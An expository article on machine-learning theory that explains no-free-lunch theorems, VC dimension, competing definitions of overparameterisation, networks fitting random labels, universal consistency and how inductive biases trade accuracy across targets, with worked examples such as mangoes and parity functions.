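# Why no learning algorithm does well on every data distribution in the overparameterised setting

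## Distributions, hypothesis classes and what overparameterised means

In machine learning, a learning algorithm, or learner, takes a sample of labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling new ones. No learner does well on every possible source of examples. The no-free-lunch theorems make this exact. They have a precursor in David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction, which is that past observations do not logically settle anything about what comes next. The theorems matter most when the learner can choose among so many rules that many of them fit the sample perfectly but differ in how they label everything else. That is roughly what "overparameterised" means. Large neural networks seem to be overparameterised, since they often have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, yet they label new data well. Researchers disagree about why, partly because the basic terms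 are used loosely.

### Samples, hypotheses and loss

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the terms with a mango stall in Groningen, an example adapted from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). A shopper wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones before buying, using only colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Each mango is then a point in a square, labelled good or bad. The mangoes the shopper has already tasted are the sample. A hypothesis is a function that labels every point of the square good or bad, including points where no mango has yet turned up. The learner is the procedure that turns the sample into a hypothesis.

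Behind the sample stands a distribution, the unknown source from which mangoes arrive, each independently of the last. The theory assumes that future mangoes come from the same distribution as the tasted ones. This is already a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, as Sterkenburg and colleagues remark, though it is not the one in dispute. It allows a definition of what the learner is after. The loss of a hypothesis h on a distribution D (in full, its population loss) is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example:

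L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], where the example (x, y) comes from D.

The training loss is the fraction of the sample that h mislabels. The shopper can compute the training loss of any hypothesis but not its population loss. Generalisation concerns how well the first predicts the second.

A learner chooses from a set of hypotheses called its hypothesis class. The shopper might consider only straight lines across the square, with mangoes on one side predicted to be good. Empirical risk minimisation returns a hypothesis in the class with the lowest training loss. The distribution is realisable by the class if some line separates all good mangoes from bad ones, including future ones, without error. If the good mangoes, which are neither too hard nor too mushy, form a disc in the middle of the square, the distribution is not realisable and even the best line has a positive loss.

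The richness of a class matters more than its number of members, which is infinite even for lines. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can shatter three points that are not in a row, but no set of four. For example, if four mangoes sit at the corners of a square and only one diagonal pair is good, no line separates the good from the bad. Course notes from the University of British Columbia (UBC) put the expected largest gap between training loss and loss across the class at the order of √(d/n) for VC dimension d and n examples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the distribution.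 This guarantee is useful when d is 3 and n is 10,000, but it tells us nothing once d reaches n.

A small class has the opposite weakness, because it may contain no good function. The learner also can't tell which small class to use from size alone. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example. Take functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves, with arithmetic modulo 19, and suppose the sample is f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the same three points and gives f(0) = 9. The function f(x) = x belongs to the class of 361 linear functions, while the cubic belongs to a class of 130,321 functions that can fit any three labels. This difference in size doesn't justify choosing f(x) = x, because the cubic also belongs to a class of only 361 functions,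 those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and the sample gives no reason to prefer one class of 361 over the other.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer f(x) = x to the cubic. The choice of a hypothesis class is also a bias, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a restriction, as opposed to a preference. When the class contains both functions, the preference determines which one the learner chooses. A good preference is usually described as a preference for simplicity, and one way to measure simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs a given object. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards hypotheses that are simple by this or some other stated measure.

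The complexity of a function depends on the language chosen to describe it. A translator between two programming languages has a fixed length, so changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a constant, but for objects as small as functions on 19 numbers, that constant can be much larger than the differences in complexity between them. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference among hypotheses can be recast as a preference for short descriptions by giving the preferred hypotheses the short codewords. Calling a bias "simple" therefore says very little unless the language is specified.

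### Parity functions

The mango example can't show what goes wrong in a rich class, because similar mangoes tend to taste alike. Parity functions can, because they can give different labels to inputs that differ in a single bit. An input is a string of bits, say ten of them. A parity function picks out some of the positions and gives the label 1 if an odd number of the bits there are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the chosen positions are 2, 3 and 7, the input 0110001000 has three 1s there, so its label is 1. Flipping the seventh bit changes the label to 0, but flipping the fifth has no effect. Each of the ten positions is either chosen or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 parity functions, including the one that ignores every bit and always gives 0.

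A learner who knows that some parity function produced the labels can eliminate the functions that don't fit the examples. The first example rules out exactly half of the 1,024 parity functions, unless its input is all zeros. Each further example halves the remaining functions if its input is independent of the earlier ones, meaning that it is not a bitwise sum of some of them. If it is such a sum, the earlier examples already determine its label. Five independent examples therefore leave 1,024 / 2⁵ = 32 parity functions that fit. Five random ten-bit strings are independent about 97% of the time; otherwise more than 32 functions remain.

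All 32 functions have zero training loss, but they differ on fresh inputs. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that any two distinct parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. This is because there is at least one bit that one function uses and the other ignores. However the other nine bits are set, the functions agree for one value of that bit and disagree for the other. So the learner's loss on fresh inputs is 0 if it picks the right function, and one half, the same as random guessing, if it picks any of the other 31.

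The distribution is realisable and has no noise, so neither a poor class nor noise explains the difficulty. A preference for short programs doesn't help much either. A program for a parity function needs a short fixed routine plus ten bits to name the positions, whereas a typical labelling of all 1,024 inputs has no description much shorter than 1,024 bits. The preference therefore favours parities over most other labellings, but does far less to choose between one parity and another. Gastpar and colleagues note that even a simple fully connected neural network can represent the whole class, and that certain special architectures provably learn a part of it by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples.

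### Four definitions of overparameterisation

"Overparameterised" usually means that a model has more parameters than training samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, uses this definition and adds that training can interpolate, that is, reach zero training loss. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more careful definition, in which a network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than the number of examples times the number of outputs. For smooth networks and almost all training sets, the parameter settings that fit perfectly, if any exist, then form a surface whose dimension is the number of excess parameters. With 1,000 parameters, 100 examples and one output, that surface has 900 dimensions.

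Gastpar and colleagues list this parameter count along with two other common definitions. One is that the class can fit arbitrary labels, meaning that for some number m much larger than the sample size n, it can produce every labelling of any m distinct inputs. The other is that the class has a VC dimension much larger than n. They then propose their own definition, based on how this richness affects learning.

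The definition uses a hypothesis class H and a finite set of distributions, each realisable by H. A learner receives n examples drawn from one of these distributions, which is chosen uniformly at random. The pair of H and this set is (α, β, n)-learnable if some learner achieves loss below α with probability at least 1 − β, over both the choice of distribution and the draw of the sample. Otherwise, the pair is an (α, β, n)-overparameterised setting.

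Suppose the set contains 1,024 distributions, one for each parity function, all with uniformly random inputs. After five examples, at least 32 functions still fit the data and are equally likely. A hypothesis can have loss below ¼ on at most one of them, because any two disagree on half the inputs. Any learner's loss therefore falls below ¼ with probability at most 1/32, and the setting is (¼, β, 5)-overparameterised for every β below 31/32. With 20 random examples the setting is no longer overparameterised, since about 999 times in 1,000 only the true function fits them all. The same is true, by a smaller margin, if the sample stays at five and the set shrinks to the ten distributions in which the label copies a single bit. A learner that looks for single-bit rules then finds the right one at least three times in four. Being overparameterised is thus a relation between a class, a set of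 distributions and a sample size, not a property of a network alone.

The definition averages success over the distributions, so a large β means that every learner fails on many of them, not just on a single pathological case. The definition also doesn't require the class to express every labelling. Parity functions fail the arbitrary-labels definition because they always give the all-zero input label 0, and the labels of 1000000000 and 0100000000 determine the label of 1100000000. Gastpar and colleagues think it rigid to exclude such classes, and the example supports them, because a learner with five examples is just as helpless as it would be if every labelling were possible.

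The three common definitions usually imply the new one, by way of the VC dimension. A class that can fit any labels on m inputs has VC dimension at least m. A large parameter count also implies a large VC dimension for many networks, though not for all classes. Gastpar and colleagues rely here on a 1994 theorem by Wolfgang Maass, which shows that under mild assumptions the VC dimension of networks with at least three layers grows in proportion to their number of connections, and on similar results for other network types. A large VC dimension leads to failure because, if the class shatters d inputs, there is a distribution for each of their 2ᵈ labellings. A sample of n examples covers at most n of the inputs and gives no information about the labels of the rest, so any learner's loss, averaged over these distributions, is about (d − n)/2d or more. With a sample half the size of the VC dimension,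 this is a quarter.

The number of parameters can overstate or understate how flexible a class is. A linear function of ten inputs has ten weights. Inserting a layer of ten linear units before the output raises the count to 110 but leaves the set of functions unchanged. Conversely, a class with one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* describes the classifiers that label a number x by the sign of sin(ωx), where the single parameter ω sets the frequency of the wave. For any number of suitably placed points and any choice of labels, some ω labels every point correctly. Judged by VC dimension, this class is overparameterised at every sample size, even though its parameter count makes it underparameterised with just two examples.

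Even when adding parameters makes a hypothesis class richer, it doesn't necessarily make a given target harder to learn. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, in the quadratic networks it studies, adding parameters beyond a certain width no longer raises the number of examples needed to recover the target exactly.

The parameter count is also a poor guide to how much data a network can be trained to fit. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured the largest sample that a network fits. They trained on a small sample, checked for 100% training accuracy, and started afresh on a larger one, continuing until the network failed and three further attempts confirmed the failure. They also checked that each run had reached a minimum. Parameter counting puts the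 limit at as many examples as parameters. On a dataset of 20 million synthetic images in ten classes, the networks fitted far fewer images than that when the labels were random. With the correct labels, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) fitted more. The limit therefore depended on the labels and did not match the parameter count in either case.

### Networks that fit random labels

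Older evidence made this an urgent matter for practical networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on random labels. They used CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as dogs and airplanes. They replaced every training label with a class chosen at random, kept it fixed throughout training, and used the same settings as for the true labels. Their main network was a small version of Inception, a convolutional architecture, with 1,649,402 parameters.

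When trained on the true labels without the usual regularisation, this network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. When trained on random labels, it again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. The training loss is therefore zero in both cases, while the test loss rises from about 14% to about 90%. The other networks gave similar results.

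| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

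Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training data when random noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception fitted 95.20% of random labels and scored 0.11% on test images. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For their preprocessed version of CIFAR10, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

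The firmest conclusion is that no explanation of the 85.75% can rest only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples, because the two runs shared all three. A guarantee that depends only on the hypothesis class and the sample size has to cover the random labels too, so it cannot put the loss below about 90%, which is useless for the true labels. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), a republication by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, describes the test as one of effective capacity, meaning the size of the set of hypotheses that training can reach, as opposed to the set that the architecture can express. This capacity turned out to be large enough to memorise CIFAR10.

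The experiment shows that some networks can fit random labels, but it is sometimes wrongly taken to mean that networks will fit anything. The small Inception had about 33 parameters for each label, so its success is compatible with the limits that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found later. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, AlexNet failed to fit the random labels, although Inception and the fully connected networks still fit them. The networks also train more slowly on random labels and can fit larger samples when the labels are correct, which suggests that they favour some of the hypotheses that fit the data over others.

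A learning algorithm needs some preference among the classifiers that fit its data, because good ones can be very rare. For linear classifiers on data from a logistic model (a standard model of noisy yes-or-no labels), *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) shows that when there are few examples relative to dimensions, only an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the data perform as well as the one a certain linear program selects. The gap closes as the number of examples grows. A classifier that fits the data perfectly can therefore perform well or badly, and the cases where a perfect fit does no harm are called benign overfitting.

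Whether CIFAR10 is an overparameterised setting in the sense of Gastpar and colleagues depends on the set of distributions one considers. The random-label runs suggest that the small Inception can produce practically any labelling of the 50,000 training images. If it can, and the set consists of all those labellings, then at least half the images are new to a learner trained on 25,000. It gets nine in ten of their labels wrong on average, so no learner can bring its average loss over the set below 0.45. But almost every labelling in the set is noise, and only one is the labelling people care about, in which pictures of dogs carry the label "dog". Gastpar and colleagues grant that a critic may deny that their definition holds in the cases of interest, and such a critic would most naturally question the choice of distributions.

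## Why every learner fails on some distribution

For any learner, there are distributions on which it does badly and another learner does well. One way to prove this is to average the learner's performance over every possible labelling of the inputs. Another is to find, for each learner, a single distribution on which it fails. Both proofs use the fact that the labels of inputs in the sample don't logically constrain the labels of inputs outside it.

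### Averaging over every labelling

Suppose there are only four possible inputs, a, b, c and d, each labelled 0 or 1, and the sample contains a with label 1 and b with label 0. Of the 16 possible labellings, four fit the sample, one for each way of labelling c and d. A learner that predicts 1 for both c and d gets both right in one of these four labellings, one right in two, and neither right in the last. Its average accuracy on c and d over the four labellings is therefore one half, and the other three possible predictions give the same average.

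Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general case by counting. With n inputs and k possible labels, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit any m observations, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give a particular label to any unseen input. In their example with arithmetic modulo 19, the three known values leave about 288 quintillion functions. About 15 quintillion of these give f(0) = 0, and the same number give f(0) = 9. All of these functions produce the same sample, and the learner's predictions depend only on the sample, so the count is the same however the learner uses it. The theorem also has versions for learning to learn and for Kolmogorov complexity.

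*A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) describes the result as a conservation law, in which positive performance in some situations is balanced by equal negative performance in others. *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio* (Harris, 2001) restates a corollary that also covers noisy labels. Each input has its own probability of carrying the label 1, and a learner's score is its accuracy on the inputs missing from the sample. If the sample is smaller than the number of inputs that can occur, the difference between two learners' scores integrates to zero over all possible settings of those probabilities, weighted equally. This is because the probability of label 1 at an unseen input averages one half over the settings, whatever the sample contains. The corollary does not show which situations favour which learner, so Harris had to work out separately when one way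 of growing decision trees beats another.

Wolpert (1996) shows in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, loosely speaking, for any learners A and B, A has the lower expected error on unseen inputs for as many targets as B does. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the sample, testing several methods on it and choosing the best. Over all targets, cross-validation does no better or worse than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the worst method.

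Wolpert (1995) notes that the equality holds for zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, but not for squared error. If an unseen label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a prediction of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, while a prediction of 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. A learner that predicts values between 0 and 1 therefore has an advantage over one that predicts only 0 or 1, but it would have this advantage even without looking at the data.

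Wolpert also concludes that a low training loss, a small VC dimension and a large sample do not together make it probable that the error on unseen inputs is small. This seems to contradict the guarantee based on VC dimension, but the two are compatible. Suppose 100 inputs lie on a line, their labels are coin flips, and the hypothesis class contains only thresholds, which label everything below some point 0 and everything above it 1. If the learner is trained on 20 of the inputs, only 21 of their 2²⁰ possible labellings fit a threshold, so a perfect fit happens about once in 50,000 samples. Even then, the other 80 labels are still coin flips. The VC guarantee still holds because such fits are rare, but inferring from a good fit that the hypothesis is good requires some reason to think that the labels were not coin flips.

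### Finding a bad distribution for each learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a theorem that doesn't require averaging over the labellings in its conclusion. Let A be any learner for problems with two labels, and let the sample size m be less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution D with two properties:

1. Some function labels D without error.
2. With probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the sample S, L_D(A(S)) ≥ 1/8.

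*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) contains a machine-checked version of the proof. *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) contains a shorter proof, which is easiest to follow with m = 50.

Suppose 2m = 100 inputs are equally likely and each is labelled by a fair coin flip, which amounts to choosing one of the 2¹⁰⁰ labellings at random. The learner then draws m = 50 examples. These contain at most 50 different inputs, so at least half of the 100 remain unseen. The coin flip that labelled an unseen input had no influence on the sample, so the learner's prediction for that input is wrong with probability ½. A fresh example is unseen with probability at least ½, so the expected loss, averaged over the labellings and the samples, is at least ¼.

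If the learner's expected loss, averaged over labellings, is at least ¼, then its expected loss is at least ¼ for some labelling. The distribution D consists of the 100 inputs with the labels from that labelling. The labelling makes no errors on D, so the first property holds.

The last step uses the lower bound on the expected loss to bound the probability q that the loss is ⅛ or more. The loss is never above 1, and it is below ⅛ with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is at most q + (1 − q)/8. Since the expected loss is at least ¼, q must be at least 1/7.

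The textbook proof uses pairs of labellings instead of coin flips. For any unseen input, it pairs each labelling with the one that differs from it only at that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same sample, so the learner makes the same prediction at that input for both, and the prediction is right for one and wrong for the other.

The bound of ¼ assumes that the 50 draws all hit different inputs, which almost never happens. All 50 draws miss a given input with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. About 60 inputs therefore remain unseen, and the average loss is about 0.30, even for a learner that memorises every label it has seen. An exercise in the textbook extends the bound to other sample sizes. If there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, for a whole number k ≥ 2, some distribution gives an expected loss of at least ½ − 1/(2k). The table compares this bound with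 the exact average loss of the memorising learner.

| Draws from 100 equally likely inputs | Inputs unseen, on average (%) | Average loss over all labellings | Textbook's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4 | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| 25 | 77.8 | 0.389 | 0.375 |
| 50 | 60.5 | 0.303 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 0.183 | none |
| 200 | 13.4 | 0.067 | none |
| 500 | 0.7 | 0.003 | none |

The lower bound of 1/7 on the probability of failure is also far too low in this example. At least 50 inputs are unseen, and their labels are set by fair coin flips. For the loss to be below ⅛, the learner must get at most 12 of these labels wrong, which has a probability of less than 1 in 6,500. So there is a labelling on which the learner fails with probability above 99.98%. The bound is so low because the last step of the proof uses only the average and range of the loss.

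With infinitely many inputs, k can be as large as one likes, so MLweb's *No free lunch theorems* gives the bound as ½ − ε for any sample size and any ε above zero. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) extends the theorem to a continuous range of inputs, the numbers between 0 and 1, by dividing that interval into 2n equal pieces, where n is the sample size, and giving each piece a single label.

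For a sample of size m and any hypothesis class of VC dimension at least 2m, the bad distribution can be one that the class realises. Larger samples reduce the lower bound on the loss, but not to zero. For a class of VC dimension d and a sample of m > d/2, Sutherland proves that some realisable distribution gives a loss above (d − 1)/(32m) with probability above 1/100. This distribution is very uneven. With d = 101 and m = 1,000, one input has a probability of 97.5% and the other hundred share the remaining 2.5%. A sample of 1,000 contains only about 25 draws from those hundred, so most of them remain unseen, and the lower bound on the loss is about 0.003.

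### Different learners fail on different distributions

The bad distribution depends on the learner and on the sample size, so the theorem does not provide a single distribution on which every learner fails. Suppose one learner memorises the labels in its sample and predicts 0 for all other inputs, while another does the same but predicts 1. With 50 draws from the 100 inputs, the first learner has no loss if all the labels are 0 and an expected loss of about 0.61 if they are all 1. These results are reversed for the second learner.

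For most learners, the bad labelling is less obvious. Reversing the learner's predictions may not produce one, because these change with the sample, and a labelling that contradicts the predictions from one sample may agree with those from another. The proof therefore averages over labellings to show that a bad one exists, without constructing it.

Some other learner always does well on the distribution where the first one fails. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's simplest example is a learner that can return only the correct function. A less extreme example is a learner that has a short list of candidates, including the correct function, and returns one that fits the sample. With 50 draws and a list of 100 labellings, the probability that any candidate with a loss of ⅛ or more fits the sample is at most 100 × (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 13%. This learner therefore achieves a loss below ⅛ at least 87%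 of the time, but only because somebody has already narrowed 2¹⁰⁰ labellings to 100 without excluding the correct one.

The theorem also applies to learners that randomise. Their coin flips are independent of the unseen labels, so on average over the 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, half of their predictions on unseen inputs are still wrong. A learner that guesses every unseen label at random has an expected loss of 0.30 on every labelling. Guessing protects it from an expected loss of 0.61 but also rules out one near zero. No learner can have a worst-case expected loss below 0.30, because no learner's average over the labellings is below 0.30.

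The claim that every learner fails on some distribution is easily confused with the claim that every learner fails on the same distribution. Sutherland discusses a related theorem by Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) about learners with limited computing time. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, for any such learner there is a distribution on which it does no better than random guessing, even though a small circuit could produce acceptable answers. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that building a system with human-like abilities is intractable. Sutherland objects that the theorem does not identify which distributions are hard. A distribution in which the right response is always "banana please" is easy to learn, and the theorem does not establish whether human-like behaviour is easy or hard to learn.

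### Average and worst-case loss, on seen and unseen inputs

Schaffer's and Wolpert's results depend on the weight each labelling receives. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) says the crucial assumption is that all distributions are equally likely. Suppose instead that, with probability one half, all 100 labels are 0, and that otherwise every labelling is equally likely. After 50 draws, the learner that predicts 0 for unseen inputs has an average loss of about 0.15, while the learner that predicts 1 has one of about 0.45.

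In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accept Schaffer's law as mathematics, but argue that a sum that ignores how often each target occurs matters only in a uniformly random universe. They propose weighting each target by its probability. The weighted measure is conserved only if the world has certain symmetries, and they see no prior reason to believe that it does.

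This objection does not affect the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, whose conclusion involves no weights. But that conclusion is only that at least one bad distribution exists, which would allow a learner to fail on one bizarre labelling and succeed on all the rest. The proof rules this out in the example of 100 inputs and 50 draws. If the learner's chance of a loss below ⅛, averaged over all labellings, is less than 1 in 6,500, then it has at least an even chance of a loss that low on fewer than one labelling in 3,000. So the learner fails on almost all labellings, though the few on which it succeeds could be the ones that occur in practice.

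The theorems also differ in the error they measure. Schaffer and Wolpert count only errors on inputs outside the sample, while Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David count errors on all fresh examples, including those that repeat an input from the sample. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), counting only errors outside the sample is meant to set aside a learner's ability to reproduce its training data, which is usually of no interest and can mislead.

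Whether all learners are equal on average depends on whether the loss counts inputs already in the sample. On inputs outside the sample, the learner that remembers its sample and one that always predicts 0 are both wrong half the time on average. Over all fresh examples, including repeats of inputs in the sample, the first has an average loss of 0.30 after 50 draws from 100 inputs, and the second 0.50. Remembering helps only on inputs that come up again, and in most practical problems very few do. If the inputs are strings of 30 bits, all equally likely, a million examples cover less than a thousandth of them, and remembering them all reduces the average loss from 0.5 to no less than 0.4995.

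### Learners that succeed in the limit

Some learners succeed on every distribution if the sample keeps growing. Such a learner is called universally consistent, meaning that its expected loss tends towards the lowest loss any hypothesis can achieve. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, credit Charles Stone with the first proof, in 1977, that such learners exist. Stone's examples include nearest-neighbour rules, which label a new input by a vote among the labels of the most similar inputs in the sample.

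This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because the bad distribution can change as the sample grows. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers, and the learner remembers the labels it has seen and predicts 0 for everything else. On any fixed distribution without noise, the total probability of the unseen numbers shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and so does the loss. If the first 100 numbers are equally likely, 500 draws reduce the average loss over all labellings to 0.003. But if the first 1,000 numbers are equally likely, the average loss after 500 draws is 0.30. Every sample size has a bad distribution, but, as Sutherland points out, there need not be a single distribution on which the learner keeps failing however large the sample gets.

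No universally consistent learner has a convergence rate that holds for all distributions. For any learner and any rate R(n) that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a realisable distribution on which the expected loss is at least R(n) for infinitely many n. This result goes back to Luc Devroye in 1982, and Bousquet and colleagues cite it from a 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi.

We can build such a distribution from blocks of whole numbers. The first block has total probability ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on. Within each block, all the numbers are equally likely and are labelled by coin flips. If block j has N numbers, at most half of N draws are expected to fall in it, so at least half of the block is expected to remain unseen. The block therefore adds at least a quarter of its probability to the expected loss. We choose each block large enough that R(N) is below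 that amount. The expected loss is then above R(n) at infinitely many sample sizes, one for each block. A further argument is needed to replace the coin flips with one fixed labelling that works for infinitely many of these sizes.

Smaller hypothesis classes allow faster learning. Bousquet and colleagues prove that for realisable distributions and any class of at least three hypotheses, apart from some technical conditions, there are only three possibilities:

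| Best rate that holds on every realisable distribution | Example of a class |
|---|---|
| Exponential, about e⁻ⁿ | Any finite class; thresholds on the whole numbers |
| Linear, about 1/n | Thresholds on the real line |
| Arbitrarily slow | All functions on the real line (that are measurable) |

The constants in these rates may depend on the distribution. In a finite class, for example, let ε be the smallest positive loss of any hypothesis on the distribution. The probability that some hypothesis with positive loss fits all n examples is at most the size of the class times (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls exponentially in n, but very slowly if ε is tiny.

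Thresholds on the real line and on the whole numbers illustrate the difference between linear and exponential rates. On the real line, the sample shows only that the threshold lies between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. With evenly spread inputs, that gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n but never closes. On the whole numbers, it closes once the sample contains the numbers on either side of the threshold.

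Bousquet and colleagues describe the difference using Littlestone trees. Each node of such a tree is an input with a branch for each label, and for every finite path, some hypothesis in the class fits the labels along it. For thresholds on the real line, the tree can go on forever because the interval containing the threshold can always be halved. For thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 upwards, it can't, because if the first input is 50 and its label is 1, the threshold is at most 50 and only 50 possibilities remain. The best rate is exponential exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. Arbitrarily slow rates occur exactly when the class has an infinite tree of another kind, whose nodes are groups of inputs that grow by one at each level, with a branch for every labelling of the group. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three rates to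 problems with any fixed number of labels.

A class can have an exponential rate even when no single sample size is enough for all its distributions. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, the inputs form separate blocks of one input, two inputs, three inputs and so on. Each hypothesis chooses one block, labels any subset of its inputs 1, and labels everything else 0. A learner can remember the inputs labelled 1 and predict 0 for all others, so that it errs only on inputs with label 1 that it has not seen. Any one distribution has finitely many of these, so the loss falls exponentially. But for a sample of size m, an opponent can choose the block with 2m inputs, and the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem applies unchanged.

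Bousquet and colleagues argue that rates for a fixed distribution describe practice better than worst-case guarantees, because the source of the data usually stays the same while the learner collects more. This is a fair criticism of letting the worst distribution change with the sample size. However, someone with 10,000 examples wants to know the loss at that sample size, and an exponential rate with unknown constants gives no useful bound on it. The definition of an overparameterised setting also fixes the sample size, so a universally consistent learner can be in one at every sample size.

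### Distributions with limited entropy

Another objection to the theorem is that its bad distribution makes the inputs equally likely, whereas real data are uneven. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, ask what happens if one limits how widely the data may spread. Their measure is Rényi entropy, which for a distribution Q and a number α other than 1 is

H_α(Q) = (1/(1 − α)) ln Σ Q(z)^α, where the sum runs over every z with positive probability.

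At α = 1, the Rényi entropy is defined as the Shannon entropy. The exponential of the entropy is an effective number of possible data points. For 100 equally likely inputs with fixed labels, this number is 100 at every α. If one input has probability 0.9 and 100 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, it is 101 at α = 0, about 17 at α = ½ and about 2.2 at α = 1, because a higher α gives less weight to rare inputs.

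Suzuki and Wang prove that the failure persists under such a limit. For any learner and any sample of at most n₀ examples, there is a bad distribution whose effective number of inputs is no more than 2n₀. With two labels, the loss is again at least ⅛ with probability at least 1/7. With ten labels, the expected loss is at least 0.45. To prove this, they choose 2n₀ inputs, make them equally likely, and apply the old theorem to them, so the bad distribution is still uniform, but on a smaller set.

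Suzuki and Wang prove a new guarantee in the other direction. For any hypothesis class, the gap between training loss and population loss is small once the sample is large enough relative to the effective number of data points. They call the result tight because the required sample grows roughly in proportion to that number, as it does in the lower bound. But the constants differ greatly. For 100 equally likely inputs and a gap of 0.1, the lower bound requires more than 50 examples, while the term containing the entropy in the guarantee alone is about 7.8 million. A learner that only memorises its sample has an average loss below 0.07 after 200 examples.

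Suzuki and Wang use their guarantee to explain why networks that fit random labels do badly on new data. Replacing a fixed label with a uniformly random choice among ten makes the effective number of data points ten times as large, so the guarantee requires a sample roughly ten times as large. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, but it is a weak explanation, because a looser upper limit on the gap does not imply that the gap itself has grown.

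The guarantee must also hold for a learner that memorises its sample and is wrong about everything else. For that learner, the gap equals the probability that a fresh input is not in the sample, so the guarantee can be useful only when most fresh inputs are already in the sample, which is rarely true of photographs. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theory can't explain the success of existing large models, since estimating the entropy reliably would take at least as much data as the guarantee requires. Their proof also covers only deterministic learners that ignore the order of the examples, which excludes stochastic gradient descent.

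The entropy version answers the objection that the theorem relies on data spread evenly over a huge space, since a small set of inputs is enough. But it limits only how the data are spread, and still allows any labelling. A learner with too few examples to see most of the inputs can do well only if its predictions for the unseen inputs happen to fit their labels.

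## How a bias towards some hypotheses costs accuracy on others

An inductive bias that improves accuracy on some targets reduces it on others. This tradeoff is nearly all-or-nothing when the bias is a choice of hypothesis class, and more gradual when it is a set of prior weights. In kernel regression, the total learnability across targets is fixed, so the choice of kernel can redistribute it but not increase it.

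### Two classes of 361 functions

In the arithmetic example modulo 19, both f₁(x) = x and a cubic f₂ fit the labels at 4, 8 and 11. Let H₁ be the 361 linear functions, which include f₁, and H₂ the 361 cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include f₂. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the situation is formally symmetric. A learner restricted to H₁ does well if the true function is f₁ and badly if it is f₂, and a learner restricted to H₂ does the opposite.

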